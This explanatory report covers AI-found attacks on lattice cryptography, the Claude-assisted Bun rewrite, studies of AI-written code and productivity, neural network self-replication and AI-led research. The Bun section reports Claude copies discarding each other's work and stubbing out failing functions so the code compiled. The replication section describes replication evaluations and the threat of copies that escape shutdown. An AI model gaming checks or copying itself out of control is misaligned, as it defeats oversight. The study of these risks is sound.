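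Both standards use structured versions of learning with errors. In the toy example earlier, the first sample had the public numbers 5, 12, 20, 9, and the other samples had unrelated numbers. A structured version might get the second sample's numbers by moving each of these one place along, which gives 9, 5, 12, 20. The owner then has to store only one set of numbers, and calculations are faster, but the pattern might also help an attacker.

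Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, a report in Slovak, says the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time if the problems grow in a certain way. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponential time.

An algorithm like this can be much better on enormous problems but useless on ordinary ones. In a made-up example, the old attack takes 2^(n/5) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

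| Size of problem | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 2²⁰⁵ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,048,576 | about 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵ | 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ |

The new attack is far worse in the first row, which is closer to the sizes people use. It does much better in the second row, but both numbers there are absurdly large.

The real algorithm has the same problem. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, reviewed the result, and Root.cz reports the group's preliminary estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) gives a consistent figure, putting the amount of computation required at a number with at least 302 digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of quantum bits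 the computer would need, which seems to confuse the size of the machine with the number of steps it would take. Nobody could carry out the attack under either description.

### Checking a proof that nobody can run

Researchers can often confirm an attack on a cipher with fewer rounds by recovering a key, but nobody has a quantum computer large enough to test this algorithm even on small problems of the relevant kind. They can only check its mathematics, and mistakes in this area are common. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) discussed an earlier quantum algorithm that seemed to solve learning with errors in polynomial time. Two researchers found a bug in its ninth step, and its author couldn't fix it. In August 2026 a researcher at Amazon's cloud computing division claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. According to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum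 Cryptography Broken?* (fprox), that claim also failed, and someone published a refutation in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Anthropic released Lean proofs of its paper's main claims, according to Root.cz. Lean would reject a proof with a gap like the one in 2024 if the formal version included that step. It can't check whether the formal statement means what its authors intended, so people still have to read the definitions and assumptions. A proof about very large problems also doesn't establish how much computation an attack on a real key would take.

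Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports the company's claims that the method is far slower than existing attacks at real key sizes and that its tests found no way to make it a practical threat. Anthropic also said that the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

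The review group agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the group found that the new method would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group nonetheless expects improvements soon and doesn't know whether they could ever threaten the real standards. The group advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers, combine schemes based on different mathematics and use the highest security level they can. It also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of public-key systems.

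Other experts disagreed about how worrying the result is. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin was concerned that later technology might exploit the weakness, especially with AI making such fast progress in mathematics.

It is less clear how much people contributed to finding the algorithm. Nadim Kobeissi, an outside cryptographer who saw a draft, wrote that it "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude", according to an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. For the July results, by contrast, Anthropic described the prompts and the division of work in some detail.

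### Familiar tools and new attacks

Most of these attacks use familiar tools. The attack on KINDI exploits a well-known type of mistake, the successful attacks on AIMer used linear algebra, and Green found no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack on HAWK. Someone who thinks that networks only imitate can cite this as support, but human cryptanalysts also combine known methods, and nobody calls that mere imitation. The original argument was that a network can't handle new cases because it never learned the underlying rules. Yet as far as anyone knows, the flaw in SpoC and the way to exploit HAWK's symmetry weren't in any text the models could have read. The attack programs also worked on keys that the models had never seen.

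Chollet said in March 2026 that models had very little ability to recombine what they know in new situations. The attack on HAWK is strong evidence against that. He and his colleagues made a more moderate claim in January that fits the evidence better. They said that AI can reliably automate tasks with relevant training text and answers a machine can check. Both conditions held for SpoC and for the test version of HAWK. The attack on AES fits the claim less well, because no program could run the whole attack and confirm that it worked.

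No model has broken a deployed standard in practice. SpoC, KINDI and HAWK were only candidates, and the attacks on AES and the lattice problems are far from practical against the real systems. No human has broken these standards either, so the models' failure to do so isn't good evidence that they can't reason.

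## Software written by AI in everyday work

Companies now use language models to change software that people depend on, and this work provides a kind of evidence that benchmarks can't. A benchmark task ends when the tests pass, but in everyday work the requirements come from customers and keep changing, the code may be ten years old, and a mistake may not show up until months later.

A company that uses AI on a project rarely repeats the project without it, so nobody knows how the work would have gone without AI. People are also more likely to write about projects that went well, and much of the information comes from companies that sell the models.

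### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which developed the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

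A Zig programmer has to say when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it can crash. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust usually releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude then traced how the program used each piece of data to work out which part of the code should release it. After a trial on three files, Sumner had as many as 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448.

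For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for bugs and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled, but a reviewer noticed that the library would later use the freed memory and then free it a second time.

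The first full draft didn't work at all. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided up and fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which the team had written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on either version. The Linux tests numbered about 60,000, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked that none were being skipped.

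Some copies of Claude ran commands that set aside or discarded other copies' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, much as other models have passed tests without doing the work. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

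Sumner made the main design decisions, which were to translate everything at once and keep the program's structure the same. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had caused it instead of correcting the code by hand.

Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year without AI. The model usage cost roughly $165,000. Nobody tested his estimate, and he says the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI. The rewrite is therefore good evidence of what one engineer can do with these tools, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make the work.

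### What the tests missed

Users and developers later found 19 things that worked in the old version but not in the new one, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. The team has fixed all of them. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

For example, one line of the Zig code registered a file for automatic reloading and checked the result. Claude translated the check into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent, but the compiler removes that command and everything inside it from released versions. As a result, the developers' own version registered the file, but the released program never did.

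Such mistakes fit the argument about imitation fairly well, because the translated code looked like the original but behaved differently. But a human translator could easily make the same mistakes, and a translation that only looked right would have failed far more of the tests.

The port also suggests that Yellin was too strict when he said that a program must be exactly right. The new version had 19 known faults, but it fixed 128 in the last Zig version. After 2,000 builds in a row, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Some of this improvement came from work the team did after the translation. The old code may also have been easy to improve on. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) writes that early on, Sumner often rushed into problems he wasn't ready for and produced mediocre engineering as a result. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't a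 neutral observer either.

Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked this by searching his own copy of Claude Code and found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files. He later added that the Rust version was still available only through Bun's early-access channel, not in an ordinary release.

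### Why a port is easier to check than a new design

If a working original exists, you can run it to find out what the new version should do. One of the 19 faults involved text in a format that normally uses an even number of bytes. When the text ended with an extra byte, the Zig version ignored it, but the Rust version crashed. The team restored the old behaviour. In a new program, someone would have to decide whether to ignore the byte, report an error or do something else before anyone could write a test for it.

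A faithful port also copies the original's mistakes. Claude copied an error from the Zig code that miscounted the end of a list by one. Elsewhere, Claude left in a temporary number that lowered a limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects then reached the lower limit and ran into the old error.

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto said that Bun could now switch to almost any programming language in a week or two (quoted in Willison, 2026). That may be true of Bun, which has thorough tests, but a project with less thorough tests, or with tests tied to its current language, would be much harder to move safely.

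For the same reason, the port doesn't refute Chollet's 2017 claim that no network could turn a product description into a codebase. The old code was an extremely detailed description. Still, Claude had to work out some things the Zig code didn't state, such as which part of the program should release each piece of memory.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025.

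The share of code written by AI depends heavily on how it is defined, and it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Suppose an AI writes 100 lines, and an engineer deletes 50 of them and adds 30. The AI wrote 77% of all the lines written, but 63% of the lines that remain. A company that labels the whole change "AI-written" would count it as 100%.

Outsiders can't repeat the companies' counts because the code is private. Both companies also sell coding models. Figures vary even within a company. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share of code written by AI at between 70% and 90%, while the engineer Boris Cherny put his own at 100%. Microsoft gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025.

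In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) independently estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to over 30 million changes on GitHub. Their figure is older than the 2026 claims and covers only one language, so it doesn't contradict them.

Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. So either Claude's share is well above 80%, or people write more code by hand than they used to, or the two figures measure different things. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent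 estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, a medium-sized software company set out to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that someone normally reviews before it becomes part of the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

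Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 to 44.3. Because other things also changed over those months, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and more as they continued.

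The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. But He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate a gain that grows over time.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects it was only 12%, which could be due to chance. The company bought as much AI use as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

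### From lines of code to finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared people who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

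| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the estimate for releases leaves out agents that work alone, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than releases. The totals also combine effects from different groups of developers, and nobody measured the full 180% in any one group.

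You would expect some of this shrinkage even if the AI's code were perfect. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing code and six for planning, testing and review. If AI made the writing instantaneous, the project would still take six days, so a developer could finish only 1.67 times as many projects. Demirer and colleagues explain their results with a more detailed version of this idea, in which later stages done by people limit the benefit of the extra code.

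App stores show a similar gap between supply and use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Most new apps failed to find an audience even before AI agents became common. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the extra apps were poor or people just hadn't found them yet.

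### Defects and thinner review

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The company handled the extra work mainly through automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
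| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Despite this, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The data provide little evidence about slow damage because they don't cover outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain.

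Other research on the quality of AI-written code is mixed. A paper by He and colleagues cites studies finding that such code adds technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and that programmers rewrite agents' code more often. It also cites a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending software written with AI help than software written without it. Inside Anthropic, many staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company calculated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

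In open-source projects, people review some AI-assisted work less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in AI-related projects. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

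### Limited understanding or slow organisations?

One explanation for the gap between code and finished products is that models don't understand well enough what the software is for. They write code that works, but people still have to decide whether it is useful and make it fit the rest of the product. The small gain in older projects fits this explanation, because old code often depends on decisions nobody wrote down, although the newer projects also used more modern technology. In the test with hidden requirements described earlier, the best model met all of them in only about a quarter of tasks, and slow review played no part in that result. Anthropic says that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

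Alternatively, the code may be good enough but have to wait for people. AI-written pull requests at He and colleagues' company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. If the models had often misunderstood the task, reviewers would probably have sent more of their work back. But many reviewers approved changes without comment, so they may have missed such misunderstandings.

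Demirer and colleagues' results show that something after the code-writing stage limits output, but they don't explain why people still do the work in those later stages. A company may require a person to approve each release, or a person may have to step in because the AI does the job badly. Demirer mentions the second possibility in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, saying that some bottlenecks are technical tasks AI isn't good at. The two explanations overlap, since companies review code slowly partly because they don't trust it.

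An experiment could help show whether slow review or the models' limited understanding is the main problem. A company could randomly give some teams more reviewers and faster approval while every team kept the same model. If those teams released more software without more failures or complaints, delay was the main problem. If they released more but customers didn't want it, or it soon needed rewriting, the models' understanding is the more likely cause. The company could also give some teams a better model without changing the review process.

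One-person projects offer an easier test because they have no approval queue. If their releases lag as far behind their code as large teams' releases do, slow organisations can't be the main reason. The main reason could still be the developer's limited time, so researchers would also need to record whether developers spend it waiting for test results, correcting the AI's misunderstandings or deciding what to build.

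## Whether a neural network can copy itself

Anyone who can copy a file can copy a neural network exactly, because a trained network is a long list of numbers. It is harder to say how much a network can do to copy itself. That could mean printing a program's own text, outputting a network's weights, moving model files to another computer or building a better successor, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In the 1930s, mathematicians settled whether a program can print its own text.

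### A program that prints itself

A program can print its own full text, but not by quoting all of it. The Python command `print('hello')` prints only `hello`. To print the whole command, the quotation would have to include the command, which includes the quotation, and so on without end.

An instruction in English shows the way out:

> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

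If "this phrase" means the words in quotation marks, anyone who follows the instruction ends up writing the whole thing again. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a Python program that works the same way:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the template itself belongs. The second line puts the template into its own gap and prints the result. In the template, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` stands for one percent sign. The template doesn't need to contain itself, because the program adds the missing part when it runs.

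Douglas Hofstadter named programs that print their own source code "quines", after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Programmers have written quines in dozens of languages. Yusuke Endoh made a loop of 128 programs, each in a different language, in which each program prints the next and the last prints the first.

Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem implies that every general-purpose programming language has a quine. According to the theorem, for any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. To get a quine, let f turn each program p into a program that prints p's text. Then f(e) prints e's text, and since e behaves the same way, e prints its own text.

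To prove this, let s(x) be the program "run x on its own text, then run whatever program comes out", for any program x. Let v be the program that takes x and outputs f(s(x)), and let e be s(v). Running e first runs v on its own text, which outputs f(s(v)). Since s(v) is e, this output is f(e), which e then runs.

With a different f, the theorem gives a program that counts its own characters or encrypts its own text. A programmer can write a network's weights into a program as a list, so the theorem also covers the software that runs a network. That software could print itself, including the weights, without the network computing anything.

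John von Neumann had a similar idea in the 1940s, before biologists knew what DNA does in reproduction. He imagined a machine containing a builder that can make any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a description of the whole machine. The builder follows the description to make a new machine. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. Without the duplicate, the new machine couldn't reproduce. Cells also use their DNA in two ways, to make proteins and to make more DNA. The Python template likewise both sets the layout of the output and fills the gap in it.

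The two lines of Python make a perfect copy, and nobody would credit them with understanding anything.

### A network that outputs its own weights

Chang and Lipson wanted a network to output its own weights. An ordinary network can't output them all at once, because it has more weights than outputs. If 100 units feed 10 outputs, that last layer alone has 1,000 weights. They looked at two networks that generate pictures of digits, which used about 1 million and 12 million weights to produce 784 pixels.

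They solved this by having the network produce one weight at a time. They gave each of its 20,100 weights a position and trained the network to output the weight at whatever position it received. Ordinary software can then go through all the positions and collect the outputs.

Chang and Lipson couldn't enter a weight's position as a plain number, because a network's output changes only a little between 5,000 and 5,001, while the weights at those positions may be very different. So they gave the network 20,100 inputs, one for each weight, and set the input for the weight they wanted to 1 and the others to 0. But connecting that many inputs to 100 units takes about 2 million more weights, which the network would also have to output, and that would require still more inputs. They filled these connections with random numbers that training never changed, and left them out of the copy. The network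 therefore reproduces only about 1% of the numbers it needs to run. A simple random-number program outside the network could supply the rest.

Training is also unusual because when gradient descent changes a weight, it also changes what the network should output for that weight. The best standard method reduced the total squared error from 90.16 to 32.10, which left the network's predictions of its weights off by about 0.040 on average. Another method replaced every weight with the network's own prediction of it, trained the network briefly, and repeated both steps. After ten rounds, the total squared error was 0.86 and the average error per weight was 0.0065.

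A network can copy itself perfectly without training if all its weights are zero, because it then outputs zero for every weight. Chang and Lipson call this the "zero quine". It is like an empty program, which in most languages prints nothing and so reproduces itself. When they repeatedly replaced the weights with the network's predictions, without training in between, the network quickly became the zero quine.

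This makes the low error of 0.86 harder to interpret, because shrinking all the weights reduces the error even if the copy is no more accurate relative to their size. Chang and Lipson say that the weights in their best solution were about as large as in a normal network, so it wasn't close to the zero quine, though it was still only an approximate copy.

A network whose weights are all zero can copy itself but can't do anything else, so the researchers also trained a version to classify handwritten digits. It got 90.41% of the test images right, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits, which means it made about 2.6 times as many mistakes. Copying suffered even more. Both skills improved at first, but then the copying error grew while the network continued to get better at digits. This may be partly because every change that helps with digits also changes the weights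 the network has to reproduce.

### Fixed points and outside machinery

Later researchers looked for fixed points, which are networks that a copying procedure leaves unchanged. In *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022), the network receives each of its own weights in turn, along with the weight's position, and its outputs become the weights of a new network. If the new weights match the old ones within a tiny margin, the network is a fixed point.

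The smallest network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If it receives its own weight as input, it outputs w × w. When the output repeatedly replaces the weight, a starting weight of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.0625, and shrinks towards zero, while a starting weight of 2 becomes 4, then 16, and grows without limit. Only 0 and 1 stay the same. In larger networks with random starting weights, the weights also go to zero or infinity.

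Training works better than repeated copying. If gradient descent trains the one-weight network to return the number it receives, a weight of 0.5 moves towards 1 instead of 0. Illium and colleagues report that Thomas Gabor and others used this kind of training on larger networks and usually got useful fixed points, accurate to within one ten-millionth.

That is far more accurate than Chang and Lipson's copy, but the task is easier because the network receives the number it has to output. It can succeed by passing that number through unchanged, as the one-weight network does when w is 1. Such a network could copy any other network just as well. Like von Neumann's copier, it duplicates a description, but it lacks his builder, which would construct a machine from that description.

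Illium and colleagues also built larger networks that used a small self-copying network in place of each weight. When the task was to add two numbers, all the small networks learned both to copy themselves and to do their part of the addition. When the task was to classify digits, some did the classifying while others only copied themselves. Removing the ones that only copied themselves barely reduced accuracy.

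Schmidgall (2021) raises a more basic objection in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, arguing that it is hard to call Chang and Lipson's network truly self-replicating because it depends on outside software for both training and copying. To copy the network, that software has to query it for each weight, collect the outputs and install them in a new network.

Schmidgall instead makes the network output that software. His program reads its own source code and trains a small recurrent network to write the code one character at a time. When the network reproduces the code without error, the program saves the output as a new file and runs it. The new program then trains its own network from random weights, so only the code passes from one generation to the next.

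This brings more of the machinery inside the system. But the program already has its source code in memory, so it could have saved that text without training a network. Schmidgall accepts that computers can copy memory trivially, but says the work is interesting for other reasons, such as self-repair and evolution.

Nothing copies itself entirely without help. A quine needs an interpreter, and a bacterium needs food. The objection that the network needs outside help is therefore a matter of degree, but it is strong here because an ordinary copy command would do the network's part faster and without errors.

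### An agent that copies its own files

An agent can use that copy command. A language model's weights are stored in files, which the computer copies exactly, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about its own weights. Copying another model's files would take the same skill. The difficult parts are getting access to the files, obtaining a computer powerful enough to run the model, and keeping the copy running.

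Researchers test whether a neural network can copy itself because an owner who can switch off one copy may not be able to switch off others elsewhere. In an early study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues grouped copying with acquiring resources and adapting to new obstacles, and called the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". They thought systems with these abilities could have far-reaching effects that would be hard to predict.

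The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it and keeping the copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models were above 60%.

AISI nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and outside the tests a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but every failed attempt would give people another chance to notice.

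The best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy running and keep it running. A model can therefore have a high average across the stages and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence.

These results are more than a year old, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than four times that of GPT-5 from summer 2025. Newer models would probably score higher on RepliBench. Their improvement in real conditions is harder to guess, because the 2025 results didn't measure performance in those conditions.

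The tests also measure what models can do rather than what they tend to do. AISI uses the term "self-replication" for copying that nobody explicitly asked for, and it reported only limited evidence that models could do this outside controlled settings.

### How much of its successor does Claude build?

A model's successor isn't a copy of it, because the successor has different weights and perhaps a different design. Its developers also want it to do things that the old version couldn't.

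AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that each version of Claude helps build the next. Claude writes most of the company's code, runs experiments, produces training data, and automates evaluations and safety audits. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, adds that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

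In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The table shows the scale's lowest level and its top three.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
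| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution |

More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" or "leads" level. None of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. It notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The company also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude.

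Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 experiments and a person chooses which 100 to run. Claude's contribution to progress is less than 26% if most of the progress comes from choosing experiments well, but could be more if progress mainly depends on running many of them.

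Other measures have similar problems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. One measure they propose is capital's share of research spending, roughly the share spent on machines rather than people. Anthropic's filing provides something close to this for the whole company. In April 2026, the company's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) for the first time. But those prices aren't what the usage costs Anthropic, and a company can use a model heavily without getting much from it.

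METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses a February report in which Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, an outside reviewer, wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key areas. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff and give them more detailed answer options. The 26% figure came out months later and describes work with newer models, so METR's judgement of Opus 4.6 doesn't establish what those models can do.

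### Copying a result and finding a better one

Reproducing published research is also a kind of copying. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. Anthropic reports that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The task takes programming skill, but the model doesn't have to choose the question or the method, and the grader already knows what the results should be.

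Anthropic describes reproducing research as a prerequisite for original research, so success at reproducing research doesn't establish the ability to do original work. An original researcher also has to find a question worth asking, and no grader has the answer in advance.

Copying a model differs from improving one in the same way. A computer can check a copy by comparing every number with the original, even if nobody knows what the numbers do. An improved model has no original to match, so somebody has to decide what "better" means, think of a change that might help, and test whether it did. An agent may be able to copy its files perfectly without being able to do any of this, or may be good at improving models but have no access to its own files.

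Schmidgall's programs may be a counterexample, because they improved without any research ability. In a second experiment, each program produced two offspring with small random changes to settings such as the learning rate and network size. At most 16 programs could run at once, so the system stopped the oldest when a new one appeared. Programs that copied themselves quickly therefore left more descendants. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

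But each attempt took a few minutes at most, only a few settings could change, and the competition automatically rewarded speed. Training a leading language model costs far too much for a company to try hundreds of random variants at full size. It has to choose promising changes and test them on smaller models first, and an improvement there may not carry over to the full-sized model. If small tests predicted full-size results more reliably, a system could succeed with worse guesses about which changes to try. Without such tests, it needs much of the judgement of a good human researcher.

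Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely AI is to take over most of this work and greatly speed it up, but agreed that the possibility was serious enough to prepare for.
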